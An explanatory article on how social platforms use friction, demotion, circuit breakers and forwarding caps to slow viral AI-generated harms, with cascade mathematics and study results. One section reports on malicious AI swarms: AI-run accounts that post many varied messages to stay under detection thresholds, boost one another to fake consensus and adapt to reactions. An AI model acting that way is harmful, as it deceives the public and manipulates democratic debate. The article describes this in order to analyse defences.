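# Friction and reduced reach as tools against viral AI-generated harms

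## What are friction and reduced reach, and which AI-generated harms are they meant to limit?

On social media, friction is a design choice that makes posting or sharing slower or more effortful without forbidding it. Reach is the number of people who see a piece of content, and reduced reach means any measure that lowers that number while leaving the content online. Platforms use both as alternatives to removal, which means deleting content or blocking access to it. They used both against spam and rumours well before generative AI, which refers to systems that produce text, images, voices and video on request. Removal is often poorly suited to AI-generated material because there is a great deal of it, much of it is legal, and a platform may need hours to work out whether a clip is fake.

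About the simplest kind of friction is a delay before a post goes live, an example Frischmann and Benesch (2023) give in *Friction-in-Design Regulation as 21st Century Time, Place, and Manner Restriction*. In *The case against efficiency*, a complex-systems survey of the subject, Garland, Bak-Coleman and colleagues (2026) use the word more broadly to include slowed or narrowed distribution. It helps to distinguish friction from reduced reach, because users generally notice friction, while a platform can reduce reach without anyone noticing.

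### How a post reaches people

A post can reach someone because they follow the account that published it, because another person reposts it or forwards it in a chat, or because the platform recommends it. Recommendations put the post in front of people who have no connection with the author, in a main feed, a trending list or a column of suggested videos.

These routes reinforce one another. Renée DiResta, who studies online influence campaigns, explained in The Yale Review's *Computational Propaganda* (2018) that share buttons push a post from one cluster of people into the next, and that the platform's software often promotes it further once it has gathered momentum. The chain of shares that carries a post from person to person is called a cascade, and most cascades end early. DiResta quotes a study of some 126,000 rumours on Twitter between 2006 and 2017, in which the top 1% of false-news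 cascades reached between 1,000 and 100,000 people, while true stories rarely reached more than 1,000. A cascade's size depends on how many new viewers each viewer brings, and most of the tools below try to lower that number.

A ranked feed works in two steps. When someone opens the app, software first gathers candidates, perhaps a few hundred or a few thousand posts out of the millions available. Some come from accounts the person follows, others from strangers whose posts appealed to people with similar tastes. A model then estimates how likely the person is to like each candidate, reply to it, share it or keep watching. The platform multiplies each probability by a weight and adds the results, roughly as score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a share × chance of a share) + and so on. The highest-scoring posts go to the top. The score doesn't measure whether a post is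 true, so a false post that people are eager to share will score well unless the platform intervenes, either by keeping it out of the candidates or by cutting its score.

### The tools, from mildest to most severe

| Tool | What the platform does | Route it acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Label | Adds a visible notice to the post | None directly, though some viewers may decide not to share |
| Prompt | Asks the user to reconsider before posting or sharing | Shares |
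| Sharing cap | Limits how widely a user can pass something on | Shares |
| Demotion | Gives a post a lower place in a ranked feed or in search results | Recommendation, and also followers' feeds where the platform ranks them |
| Ineligibility for recommendation | Stops showing the post to people who do not follow its author | Recommendation |
| Pause | Stops promoting a fast-spreading post until someone has checked it | Recommendation, and shares if the platform also disables the button |
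| Removal | Deletes the post or blocks access to it | All three |

The two main kinds of label are AI labels and crowd-written notes. An AI label is a visible notice that someone made or altered the content with AI. To apply one, a platform has to know how the file was made. It may rely on provenance data, such as signed metadata or a watermark, which is attached to or embedded in the file and records how it was made. A crowd-written note is a correction or added context that users write and rate, as in X's Community Notes.

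The most important sharing cap is the forwarding cap on messaging apps, which limits how many chats or people a message can be sent to at once. A private messaging service may have no feed to rank, so nearly all of the problem comes from sharing.

Demotion usually starts with an automated prediction. Gillespie's *Do Not Recommend?* (2022) explains that platforms train classifiers to identify posts that seem misleading, risky or offensive enough to rank lower but not enough to delete. Reduced reach can also apply to search. When Twitter began labelling restricted posts in 2023, its limits included leaving them out of search results, according to Engadget's *Twitter starts putting labels on tweets with restricted reach* (2023).

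The rule that triggers a pause is called a circuit breaker, a term from stock exchanges. Garland and colleagues explain that if the S&P 500 share index falls far enough, American exchanges halt trading for some minutes or until the next day to give people time to digest the news.

The order of severity is approximate. A demotion that puts a post further down the feed than anyone scrolls is harsher than ineligibility for recommendation, which still lets the author's followers see the post. Removal isn't always final, because anyone who saved the file can upload it again. To block copies, platforms use hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with a list of known illegal files.

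Garland and colleagues sort frictions in another way, by whether users can see them, whether they depend on what a post says, and whether they widen or narrow the user's choices. A prompt is visible and leaves the decision with the user. A quiet slowdown of anything that spreads too fast is invisible and takes the decision away, but it need not depend on what a post says. Whether a friction depends on content matters a good deal in law. A cap of five forwards per message can be content-neutral, meaning that it applies whatever a message says, but a rule that demotes false posts cannot.

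### Four harms, and what the audience has to do with them

AI-generated harms differ a lot in how the damage grows with audience size. Halving the audience prevents roughly half as much harm as removal would if every additional viewer adds to the damage, but very little if the first few views do most of it.

The harm done by a deceptive fake during a crisis or an election depends heavily on how many people see and believe it before a correction reaches them. It also depends on timing, since a fabricated video of a candidate withdrawing is much less useful to its maker once the polls have closed. Slowing the spread therefore helps even when the final audience stays the same, because checking takes time and is hardest when an event is new. In 2025 Al Jazeera found that Grok, the chatbot built into X, struggled to recognise AI-generated media from conflicts, as Glauser recounts in *As Social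 Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* (2026). Some fakes can do serious harm without reaching a large audience. False messages on WhatsApp contributed to lynchings in India, and a lynching can happen even if only people in one village believe the message.

By contrast, the harm from sexual images made without consent depends much less on the size of the audience. More viewers do make it worse, but the viewers who matter most to the victim may be thirty classmates or colleagues, and they may see the picture in a group chat where no ranking system operates. If a platform demotes such an image and cuts its audience from 10,000 to 1,000, most of the injury remains, and people can still copy the file.

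Scams that use a real person's likeness fall somewhere in between. Total losses rise with the number of people who see the scam, so reducing its reach lowers them. But a single view can be enough to cost someone their savings, and a scammer can make a living from a small audience. These scams often sell fake treatments. Glauser describes AI-generated videos that use the faces of well-known doctors to gain credibility, and cites a deepfake health advertisement that used the likeness of Sanjay Gupta, a physician. Advertisers pay for their audience, so they don't need followers, shares or a place in the ordinary rankings, and most of the tools in the table don't affect them. The platform has to stop the advertisement in its advertising system or take it down.

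Mass-produced low-quality content, which many users call slop, does almost no damage per view or even per post. The harm comes from volume, as thousands of synthetic pictures and videos crowd out things people would rather have seen and perhaps make them less willing to believe real ones. A circuit breaker that monitors individual posts may never trip, because no single post needs to go viral to cause this harm. Demoting the accounts that mass-produce this content, or slowing bulk posting, addresses the cause more directly. Removal is a poor fit because a synthetic picture of a cottage, for example, usually breaks no rule.

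### How AI-made falsehoods spread on X

In *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs (2025) compared AI-generated misinformation with other misinformation on X. They collected all 82,076 misleading posts that carried a Community Note rated helpful between January 2023 and January 2025. They then used a language model to identify AI-generated posts from the text of the notes, which often state that a picture or video is synthetic. The model classified 6,024 posts (7.3%) as AI-generated. Human coders checked samples of these classifications and largely agreed with them.

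On average, the AI-generated posts drew 40% more impressions (the number of times X showed a post to someone), 17% more reposts and 48% more likes than the other misleading posts. Part of that gap came from differences other than the use of AI. The AI-generated posts carried pictures and videos more often and leaned towards entertainment, and their authors differed in other ways. With those differences held constant, the advantage shrank to a fairly modest 12% for impressions, 16% for reposts and 19% for likes.

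The AI-generated posts also came from smaller accounts, which had an average of 596,041 followers, against 881,884 for the other posts. A few very large accounts can raise such averages considerably, but these figures hardly suggest unknown people whom an algorithm happened to promote. Drolsbach and colleagues conclude that platforms cannot use account size as their main warning sign, which seems right. This also supports using tools that respond to how fast a post is spreading, whoever wrote it.

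However, a language model rated 77% of the AI-generated posts as having low believability, compared with 62% of the others, and put only about 5% of either group in the most harmful category. Actual readers may have found the posts more believable. Still, the ratings suggest that many of the viral posts were closer to jokes than to deliberate deception, and a measure that slows posts based only on how fast they spread would also slow the jokes.

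The sample limits how far these findings generalize. Users write notes about posts they have come across, and a note becomes public only after people with differing views rate it helpful, so obscure posts rarely get one. The posts in the sample drew more than 168 billion impressions in total, about two million each. The study therefore covers falsehoods that had already reached many people, and does not measure how far a typical AI fake spreads or how many go almost unseen. It covers only one platform, and because it is observational, it cannot establish that being AI-generated caused the extra spread. The data stop in January 2025, and the tools for making synthetic video have improved a great deal since then.

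### The case for friction, and the main objection

Garland and colleagues begin their case with speed humps, which one study associated with 53% to 60% lower odds of injury or death among children struck by cars. They suggest that online sharing could use something similar. Platforms earn money from attention, so they have spent years making posting and sharing effortless. People who act that quickly tend not to stop and think, and a small obstacle gives them the chance to do so.

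Their best-known example is Nextdoor, a network for neighbours. In 2016 the company replaced the blank box for reporting a "suspicious person" with a series of questions, and would not let users continue if they described the person only by race. Nextdoor reported that racial profiling fell by 75%. The number of people who gave up partway through a report rose by 50%, some of whom presumably had something real to report. Both figures come from unpublished company work, so they deserve some caution. Nextdoor has since added other prompts, including reminders to be kind.

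Some measures change the structure of the network for everybody, such as limits on group size or forwarding. Garland and colleagues think these work more reliably at scale than appeals to individual users, and they like that nobody has to rule on what is true. They compare the effect to a school of fish, in which each fish responds to only a few neighbours. A false alarm dies out after startling a few fish, while a real predator, which many fish notice at once, sets off the whole school. The comparison assumes that many people can independently see the truth, which is doubtful for a synthetic video of something that happened in private. The survey also acknowledges that nobody knows how much friction is the right amount, that repeated messages annoy people, and that short-term effects may differ from long-term ones.

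The main objection is that a hidden limit on reach can be censorship that is hard to notice and harder to appeal. Authors can tell when a post has been removed, but when it has been quietly demoted they see only low audience figures, which could have many innocent explanations. Users call this practice shadow banning. Gillespie observed that some platforms had not publicly acknowledged their reduction policies, and that those that had were guarded about them.

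Defenders of reduced reach use the slogan "freedom of speech is not freedom of reach", meaning that a right to speak does not include a right to have a company's software promote what you say. The slogan goes back to 2018, when DiResta published *Free Speech is not the Same Thing as Free Reach* in Wired, though Aza Raskin, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, is often credited with coining the phrase. Jack Dorsey, then the head of Twitter, used a version of it in 2019 to explain a ban on political advertising. In April 2023, under Elon Musk, the company described it as its enforcement philosophy in Twitter's *Freedom of Speech, Not Reach*. In the same announcement, Twitter, now X, admitted that it had not been transparent about restricting posts and promised visible labels, at first only for posts that might break its rules on hateful conduct. Users could send feedback if they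 thought the company had wrongly labeled their posts, but it did not guarantee that it would reply or restore their reach. It was still developing an appeals process.

Platforms could answer much of this objection by providing notice, reasons and a working appeal, and European law now requires them to explain many such restrictions. The objection is also much weaker against a forwarding cap that everyone can see and that treats every message alike. Cory Doctorow's *Freedom of reach IS freedom of speech* (2022) goes further, appealing to the end-to-end principle that a network should deliver what willing senders send to the people who have asked to receive it. On that view, demoting a post in the feeds of the author's own followers is wrong even if the platform announces it, because those followers chose to hear from that person. The principle does not rule out making a post ineligible for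 recommendation, since the only people who miss it never asked for it.

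## How much does slowing a post's spread cut the number of people it reaches?

The reduction depends mostly on how close the post already is to spreading by itself. Researchers measure this with the reproduction number (R), a concept borrowed from epidemiology. For a post, R is the average number of new viewers that each viewer brings by sharing it. If one viewer in a hundred shares a post, and each share reaches 90 new people, R is 0.9.

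If one viewer brings in R new viewers on average, and each of them brings in R more, the first round adds R viewers, the second R², and the third R³. Counting the first viewer, the total is T = 1 + R + R² + R³ + …, which is finite only if R is below 1. In that case, multiplying every term by R gives the same series without its first term, so RT = T − 1, and therefore T = 1/(1 − R).

At R = 0.9, one initial viewer leads to 10 viewers in all. If the platform adds a small obstacle and people share 10% less, R falls to 0.81 and the total falls to 1/0.19, or about 5.3. The 10% cut in sharing removes nearly half the audience because it applies at every round.

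The same obstacle has much less effect on a post that few people want to share. At R = 0.5 it lowers the total from 2 to about 1.8, a loss of 9%, whereas at R = 0.99 it lowers the total from 100 to about 9. These totals are averages over many posts, most of which stop spreading almost at once while a few keep spreading for a long time.

The formula no longer applies when R is above 1. If R is 1.5, a 10% cut lowers it to 1.35, and the post still grows, but more slowly. Starting from one viewer, the post would reach a million new viewers per round after about 34 rounds of sharing at R = 1.5, and after about 46 at R = 1.35. If a round lasts half an hour, the cut delays that point by six hours, which could be enough time for someone to check the post. The platform would have to cut sharing by more than a third to stop the growth.

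Even a post with R above 1 eventually stops growing, because it runs out of people who haven't seen it. In the standard epidemic model, where everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, a post with R = 1.5 eventually reaches 58% of the population and one with R = 1.35 reaches 47%. A 10% cut in R therefore removes only about a fifth of the audience at R = 1.5, compared with nearly half at R = 0.9.

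### Slowing a post early or removing it late

Removing a post stops all further views but can't undo those that have already happened. A post's half-life (h) is the time it takes to receive half of all the attention it will ever get. If attention decays exponentially, halving over each period of length h, removing the post at time t prevents a share 2^(−t/h) of its total views.

If a post's views have a half-life of one hour, removing the post after three hours prevents 12.5% of all its views. A throttle, meaning any measure that reduces a post's reach by a fixed proportion, prevents 50% if it halves reach from the start. Removal prevents more views than this throttle only if it happens within one half-life, which here is the first hour.

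The weaker the throttle, the later a removal can come and still prevent as many views. The two prevent equal shares of views when removal takes t = h × log₂(1/q), where h is the half-life and q is the share of views the throttle prevents. That is two half-lives for a throttle that prevents 25% of views and about 3.3 for one that prevents 10%. With a half-life of an hour, a throttle that prevents 80% of views is more effective than any removal that takes longer than about 19 minutes.

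A throttle that starts late, at time s, prevents only q × 2^(−s/h) of views, but the head start it needs over removal stays the same. A throttle that halves reach therefore matches or beats removal if it begins at least one half-life sooner. This matters because software can slow a post on suspicion, whereas deleting it usually requires a judgement about what it says. A platform can also combine the two. Halving reach from the start and removing the post after three hours prevents about 56% of views.

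Halving reach does not require halving sharing. At R = 0.9, cutting sharing by 11% is enough.

### How long posts stay alive

Half-lives differ greatly between platforms. *The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content* (Schneider and Rizoiu, 2023) uses half-life estimates that S. M. Graffius compiled in 2023. The last column of the table applies the exponential formula to these estimates.

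| Platform | Half-life | Share of attention still to come after 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter (now X) | 24 minutes | Practically none |
| Facebook | 105 minutes | Less than 0.01% |
| Instagram | 20 hours | 44% |
| LinkedIn | 24 hours | 50% |
| YouTube | 8.8 days | 92% |
| Pinterest | 3.75 months | 99% |

Estimates of a tweet's half-life are rough. *The Half-Life of a Tweet* (2023) used the view counts that Twitter began publishing in December 2022 and found a median of 79.5 minutes, excluding a small number of very successful, long-lasting tweets. That is more than three times the figure in the table, but a day's delay would still be far too long.

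Schneider and Rizoiu reached a more hopeful conclusion about removal after 24 hours. They modelled online discussion as a Hawkes process, in which each post raises the rate of further posts for a while. Their R, which they call potential harm, is the number of new posts that each post directly triggers. Deleting a post at a given time prevents the posts it would have triggered later, which lowers R to R′. The proportion of harm avoided is 1 − (1 − R)/(1 − R′), which comes from applying the cascade formula with and without the deletion.

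Schneider and Rizoiu fitted the model to tweets from the second half of 2022: 479,051 with the hashtag #climatescam, and 278,899 with #americafirst or #americansfirst. The median R was 0.75 for the climate tweets and 0.44 for the nationalist ones, with half-lives of about 7 and 14 minutes, respectively. At those values, removal after 24 hours avoided 29% of the harmful offspring in the climate discussion and 13% in the nationalist one. To avoid 20%, a platform could take more than a day to remove the climate tweets but only 2.2 hours to remove the nationalist ones. Schneider and Rizoiu think moderation can avoid more than half the harm from the most viral posts, those with R above 0.8, and they advise flaggers to concentrate on them.

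In Schneider and Rizoiu's model, deleting a post after a day still prevents some spread even when the half-life is seven minutes. This is partly because they assume that moderators also delete every harmful reply and repost after the same delay, so the cut repeats at each round. They also assume that attention follows a power law, which falls steeply at first and then very slowly. Their equations imply that about 14% of the direct responses to a typical #climatescam post arrive after the first 24 hours, whereas an exponential curve with the same half-life would leave essentially none.

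The benefit of late removal therefore depends heavily on how a post's spread tapers off, and the evidence on that is mixed. *Popularity Prediction for Social Media over Arbitrary Time Horizons* (2020) found that views in its dataset fell roughly exponentially over several days and did not fit a power law. Those items typically took about three days to collect most of their views, much longer than tweets take. Schneider and Rizoiu also had no record of which tweets were harmful, and assumed that harmful and harmless tweets on a topic spread in the same way.

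Facebook's removal of posts around the time of the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol offers a more direct measurement. Goldstein, Edelson and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation*, checked daily which posts by American news sources were still online and inferred when Facebook had removed the others. The median time to removal was 21 hours. Before they were removed, the 3,843 posts drew 3.8 million comments, shares and reactions. The researchers estimated that removal prevented only 21.2% of the engagement the posts would otherwise have received. A throttle that cut engagement by 25% from the start would have prevented more.

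Still, 21.2% is far more than the exponential formula gives for a 105-minute half-life. Variation in removal times probably accounts for some of the gap, because a few quick removals raise the average saving considerably. For example, if a post with a one-hour half-life has the same chance of being removed at every moment, and removal takes three hours on average, the expected saving is about 32%, compared with 12.5% if removal always took exactly three hours.

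Removal often takes much longer than a day. Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure*, analysed a European Union database in which platforms log their moderation decisions. The researchers estimated that posts removed as illegal in 2024 had stayed online for an average of 6 days on TikTok, 31 on Facebook, 87 on Instagram, 136 on Snapchat and 286 on YouTube. TikTok's average for fraud was 54 days. Platforms classify more than 99% of the content they moderate as a breach of their own terms, not as illegal, so these figures cover a small and possibly unusual minority of moderated content. The researchers left out X because its data looked suspicious.

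In a simulation of illegal posts spreading through a network of 10,006 accounts, removing posts after an average delay of less than nine hours cut the number of people exposed by about 95% or more. With a delay of one day, the cut was only about 60%. Removal after 46 days made almost no difference to how much illegal content was in circulation.

Stricter deadlines would help less than these results suggest. Platforms report that they usually act within 24 hours of being notified, so much of the delay seems to come before anyone flags the post. A deadline that starts with a complaint cannot shorten that period, but a limit that applies to every post is already in effect during it. For posts that need a longer legal assessment, Truong and colleagues suggest that platforms reduce visibility until they reach a decision.

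### Simulating the tools separately and together

*Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation* (Bak-Coleman, Kennedy and colleagues, 2022) gives the most detailed comparison of removal with milder tools. The researchers started with 1.04 billion tweets about the US election, posted between September and mid-December 2020. Analysts identified 430 misleading stories in them, and the researchers picked out the bursts of activity around each story. Their model fitted 454 of these bursts well enough to use, covering about 10.5 million posts.

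The model advances in five-minute steps. Each step has a level of "virality", which rises with the follower counts of the people who have just posted and fades as the audience tires or moves on. Virality determines the expected number of posts in the next step. The researchers fitted these relationships to each burst separately, then ran all the bursts 500 times with different interventions.

| Simulated intervention | Median fall in total posts |
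|---|---|
| Removing all posts on the story after 30 minutes | 93.8% |
| Removing all posts on the story after 4 hours | 55.6% |
| Reducing virality by 10% after 4 hours | 45.3% |
| Nudges that cut sharing by 5% | 15.2% |
| Nudges that cut sharing by 10% | 26.4% |
| Nudges that cut sharing by 20% | 40.3% |
| Banning verified accounts after three misleading stories | 12.7% |
| Modest combination | 53.3% |
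| Stronger combination | 63.0% |

Bak-Coleman and colleagues simulated stopping every post that matched the search terms for a story, presumably including posts debunking it. That is much more drastic than deleting one post, and a story outlives the individual posts about it, which helps explain why the removal figures look surprisingly good for a platform where a tweet lasts about an hour. A half-life of about five hours roughly reproduces both removal results, since the exponential formula gives 93% for removal after 30 minutes and 57% for removal after four hours.

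In the model, a 10% reduction in virality can cut posts by much more than 10%, because the expected number of posts is an exponential function of virality, exp(α + βv), where v is virality and α and β are constants fitted to each burst. If βv is 5, lowering v by 10% cuts the expected posts in that five-minute step by 39%. The 45.3% result therefore does not mean that a platform could nearly halve a story's spread by waiting four hours and then cutting shares by a tenth. The 10% nudge is closer to a cut of that size, since it shrinks each poster's audience by a tenth from the beginning, and it reduced posts by 26.4%. Sharing does multiply the effect of a small cut, though less than it would for a post with R = 0.9.

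Bans had a smaller effect than one might expect. Besides the three-strikes rule, the researchers simulated removing 1,504 accounts that had disappeared from Twitter by late January 2021. The paper reports a 30% effect with a credible interval of 10.2% to 22.7%, so at least one of those numbers must be wrong. At the time, Twitter gave its verified badge mainly to public figures and organisations. X has since sold it to subscribers, so a rule for verified accounts would now apply to different people.

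The combinations are perhaps the most useful result, because a platform might plausibly adopt each part. The modest version reduces virality by 10% for only 5% of content after two hours, and removes a fifth of that content after four hours. Nudges cut sharing by 10%, the 1,504 accounts stay banned, and the three-strikes rule covers verified accounts and those with more than 100,000 followers. Since the platform slows or removes so little content, most of the 53.3% fall presumably comes from the nudges and bans. The stronger version doubles the effect of the nudges, the share of content slowed and the reduction in that content's virality. It also halves the response times and lowers the follower threshold to 50,000, but the fall is only another ten percentage points larger.

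Nobody has tested these predictions by experiment, which would require a platform's cooperation. The model counts posts rather than viewers, and Twitter may already have been using some of the measures during the election. The researchers left out the long-running false story about Dominion voting machines because a model driven by followers would probably fail for a story with heavy news coverage.

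### Where the cascade model fails

The formula 1/(1 − R) assumes that people find a post because someone shared it. On a platform that chooses most of what its users see, sharing may bring in only a small part of the audience. Suppose the platform recommends a video to 9,000 people, and R is 0.1. The total audience is 9,000/(1 − 0.1), or 10,000. Halving sharing lowers the total to about 9,470, a reduction of only about 5%, while halving recommendations would cut it by half. In practice, friction on sharing could reduce the audience somewhat more, since shares also prompt recommendations. Truong and colleagues' simulation excluded recommendations from outside a user's network, so its results are a poor guide to feeds that rely on them.

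When someone saves a video and uploads it again, the new post starts with a fresh half-life and, unless the platform recognises the file, no restrictions. Removing the original after three hours does nothing about a copy posted after two. Slowing a single post doesn't slow its copies either, and Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that users can get around restrictions with screenshots or links to other sites. A limit on everything a user shares would still apply to a copy.

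Posts also move between platforms that work at different speeds. *Whose Advantage?* (2022) followed YouTube videos on controversial topics, and the tweets about them, for 120 days. The tweets usually stopped much sooner, while most videos were still gaining views near the end. Slowing the tweets would reduce one source of viewers, but people could still find the video through searches, recommendations and links from elsewhere. If another platform keeps sending new viewers, a low R on the first one limits how far each of them spreads the post but doesn't stop more from arriving.

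### Many small posts instead of one large one

Generative AI makes it easier to reach a large audience without any single post going viral. For example, two campaigns could each get 625,000 views. One is a single post that starts with 62,500 viewers and has an R of 0.9. The other is 10,000 differently worded posts that each start with 50 viewers and have an R of 0.2. If the platform cuts sharing by 10%, the single post falls to about 329,000 views, but the 10,000 variants still get about 610,000 in total. Each variant reaches only about 60 people, too few to trip a circuit breaker.

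Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) describe a more capable version of this strategy in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, published in *Science* in January 2026. They define a swarm as a group of AI-controlled accounts that have lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals with differently worded posts, adapt to reactions, need little human supervision and can work across several platforms. The accounts could test very large numbers of variants and copy whatever worked. They could also like and repost one another's messages, making it seem that many unconnected people had reached the same opinion.

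Friction that works by making people think does little against automated accounts. A program can easily dismiss a prompt, and a delay before posting hardly hinders an operator who can use other accounts in the meantime. A prompt also has less effect when only some of the sharing is automated. If software produces half the shares behind an R of 0.9, and a prompt reduces human sharing by 10%, R falls only to 0.855. The post then reaches a total of 6.9 viewers for each initial one, compared with 5.3 if the prompt had reduced all sharing by 10%.

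A limit on how much each account can post works without persuading anyone and doesn't depend on any one post becoming popular. If 1,000 accounts publish the 10,000 variants in a day, a cap of two posts per account leaves 2,000 posts and cuts the views by 80%. The operator would need 5,000 accounts to restore the original volume. A fairly generous cap could leave most people unaffected. The Twitter data that Truong and colleagues used for their simulation contains 81.6 million posts from 37.9 million accounts over nine days in January 2023, or about one post per account every four days. A few accounts post far more, and some of these, such as news agencies and emergency services, would need exemptions or higher limits.

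Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to look for statistically unlikely coordination, discount fake engagement in their rankings, and make mass manipulation harder through stronger verification and perhaps small subscription fees. They do not propose posting caps, but their ideas complement a cap, which limits manipulators only to the extent that new accounts are hard to get. Stronger verification would create problems for the many people who lack identity documents and for dissidents who cannot safely identify themselves.

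Accounts are not yet expensive enough to stop a determined operator. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts mass-produced in Pakistan, probably to sell later as established profiles. Meta also acted against a network of more than 500,000 accounts and pages that used AI-generated posts to find targets for gift-card fraud. Even if each account were limited to two posts a day, an operator with half a million accounts could publish a million posts daily.

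Buying an account doesn't guarantee that it will keep working, however. In September 2026 The New York Times reported that groups in China, Iran and Israel had used AI agents to open and run fake accounts, according to The Jerusalem Post. One of the Israeli companies, IntelEye, said that it had bought 10,000 accounts for defensive research but that only about 1,000 worked. At that rate, each working account costs ten times the advertised price. IntelEye's agents commented on posts to boost engagement, but the company said they had little success.

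It is uncertain how close anyone has come to a true swarm. Meta wrote in August 2026 that it had not yet seen hostile groups use autonomous agents on a large scale. Renée DiResta wrote in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026) that AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that it is unclear whether the campaigns change public opinion. The Science article cites Russia's 2016 campaign on Twitter, in which 1% of users saw 70% of the material and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout.

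The more careful operators may not want volume. *More sophistication, less slop*, an analysis by the American contractor Two Six Technologies, found that pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts on X were behaving more like people instead of flooding the platform. Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026) reported that an Iranian operation, whose removal Meta disclosed in August 2026, had attracted thousands of followers with only 35 accounts. A posting cap set high enough for ordinary users would hardly have affected it. Reach can also depend more on which accounts post than on how many posts they publish. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes AI-written posts from a single batch, some of which received tens of thousands of views and others almost none. OpenAI attributed the difference mainly to the popularity of the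 accounts that published them.

A platform could apply one limit to a whole group of accounts when an operation spreads its work across many modest ones, provided it can tell which accounts belong together. In *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams*, Grimme (2026) planted AI-written messages in real streams of posts and found that small campaigns became visible when he combined a text detector's results across users, periods and topics. But a platform that groups accounts wrongly would restrict real people who happen to be campaigning for the same cause, and Schroeder and colleagues expect attackers to imitate such campaigns. A fixed cap on each account avoids this mistake because it doesn't depend on identifying which accounts work together. If the cap rises with an account's age, though, sellers could get around it by holding accounts until they are older, and Meta's 575,000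 dormant profiles suggest that they are already prepared to do so.

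## Do caps on forwarding and resharing limit viral content?

Caps slow viral content and probably reduce the amount of it, but they do not stop a message that many people want to pass on. Most of the evidence comes from WhatsApp, which lowered its forwarding limit three times between 2018 and 2020.

WhatsApp announced a test of lower forwarding limits on 19 July 2018, after false rumours about child kidnappers spread on the app in India and mobs killed people they took for the kidnappers. *Structural Dynamics of Harmful Content Dissemination on WhatsApp* (Liu, Rahimian and Garimella, 2025) puts the deaths at more than two dozen. The Indian government had warned WhatsApp the same day that it might sue (Fortune, 2018). Until then, a user could forward a message to 256 chats at once. The test cut that to 20 worldwide and to five in India, where people forward more messages, photos and videos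 than anywhere else, according to WhatsApp's *More changes to forwarding* (2018). WhatsApp also removed the quick forward button next to pictures and videos in India. Earlier that month, it had begun putting a "Forwarded" label on messages that the sender had not written.

In January 2019 WhatsApp extended its five-chat forwarding limit worldwide. That year it also introduced a double arrow to mark messages that had passed through a chain of five or more chats, and it now labels these messages "Forwarded many times". In April 2020, as hoaxes about the pandemic spread, it limited forwarding of these messages to one chat at a time.

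WhatsApp encrypts messages so that only the sender and the recipients can read them, but it can still cap forwarding. According to WABetaInfo, a site that tracks changes to the app, each message carries a hidden counter that goes up by one whenever someone forwards it. The counter doesn't record who wrote the message or who forwarded it.

### How many people one forward can reach

The caps limit how many chats a user can forward a message to at once, but a chat can be a group, so group size matters as much as the cap. In 2018 a group could have up to 256 members, so a single forward could reach 256 people and five could reach 1,280. Most groups are smaller. In the Indian groups that Liu and colleagues studied, the median was 104 members.

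| Chats per forward | Groups of 104 | Groups of 256 | Groups of 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 26,624 | 65,536 | 384,000 |
| 20 | 2,080 | 5,120 | 30,000 |
| 5 | 520 | 1,280 | 7,500 |
| 1 | 104 | 256 | 1,500 |

The last column matters because WhatsApp has been making groups larger, which has undone part of the effect of its forwarding caps even though it hasn't loosened them. In November 2026 it began raising the maximum group size from 1,024 members to 1,500, according to WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp is rolling out larger group chats with 1500 members* (2026). One forward to a full group can now reach more people than five forwards could in 2018.

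These numbers also show which messages a cap can stop. A cascade keeps growing if R is above 1. With groups of 104 and a cap of five, that happens if more than one reader in 520 forwards the message to five groups. With a cap of one, it takes more than one reader in 104. The lower cap therefore stops messages that appeal to, say, one reader in 300. A rumour that one reader in 20 wants to pass on still has an R of about 5. (This assumes that everyone reads the message and that no two groups share members, so real values of R are lower.)

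Because the cap applies to each person, a group of 104 people can still forward a message to more than a hundred other chats, even if each member may forward it to only one.

### What the company measured

WhatsApp wrote in April 2020 that total forwards fell by 25% worldwide after it introduced its earlier limits. Later that month, it announced that the spread of highly forwarded messages had dropped by 70% since the one-chat limit began, as The Jakarta Post (2020) reported.

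Neither figure shows whether the lost messages were false. WhatsApp cannot read them, and outsiders cannot even see the counts. The company acknowledged that people forward helpful information, jokes and prayers, and that they had recently used the app to organise public support for health workers.

Part of the 70% drop may reflect people sending each message to fewer chats, rather than fewer people forwarding. If people had been sending each of these messages to 3.3 chats on average and the new limit reduced that to one, sends would fall by 70% even if just as many people passed the messages on. The count also misses messages that people save and send again as new. Forwarding on WhatsApp had also increased significantly in the weeks before the change, so some of the decline might have happened anyway. Still, a fall that large within about three weeks is hard to explain without the cap.

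### A simulated rumour in public groups

In *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?* (2019), Melo, Vieira and colleagues tested WhatsApp's forwarding limits without the company's help. They joined public political groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia, which anyone with an invitation link can enter, and collected messages from 60 days before each country's election to 15 days after it. They tracked about 784,000 distinct images and mapped the groups, linking any two that shared a member. The Indian map covered 5,839 groups and 362,739 users. In all three countries, connected groups were on average only about three links apart.

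The researchers then simulated a rumour on each map using an epidemic model with three states. Users start susceptible. They become exposed when the rumour appears in one of their groups, and infected if they decide to share it, which exposes everyone in the groups they send it to. The researchers compared caps of 5, 20 and 256 on the number of groups an infected user can reach.

The rumour reached the whole network within about 60 rounds under all three caps. Lower caps increased the time needed to infect every user roughly tenfold, and in their conclusion the researchers put the delay at up to a hundredfold compared with the original limit of 256. They concluded that caps delay content but cannot prevent a highly viral message from reaching the entire network quickly.

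The model partly guarantees this result. In its basic version nobody ever loses interest, so on a connected network the rumour must eventually infect everyone, whatever the cap. A second version, in which rumours expire, is more informative. With a cap of five, a rumour that stayed alive for 100 rounds still reached more than half of the users, and one that lasted 150 rounds usually infected nearly all of them. Rumours that expired sooner reached fewer people, so delaying them does reduce their audience.

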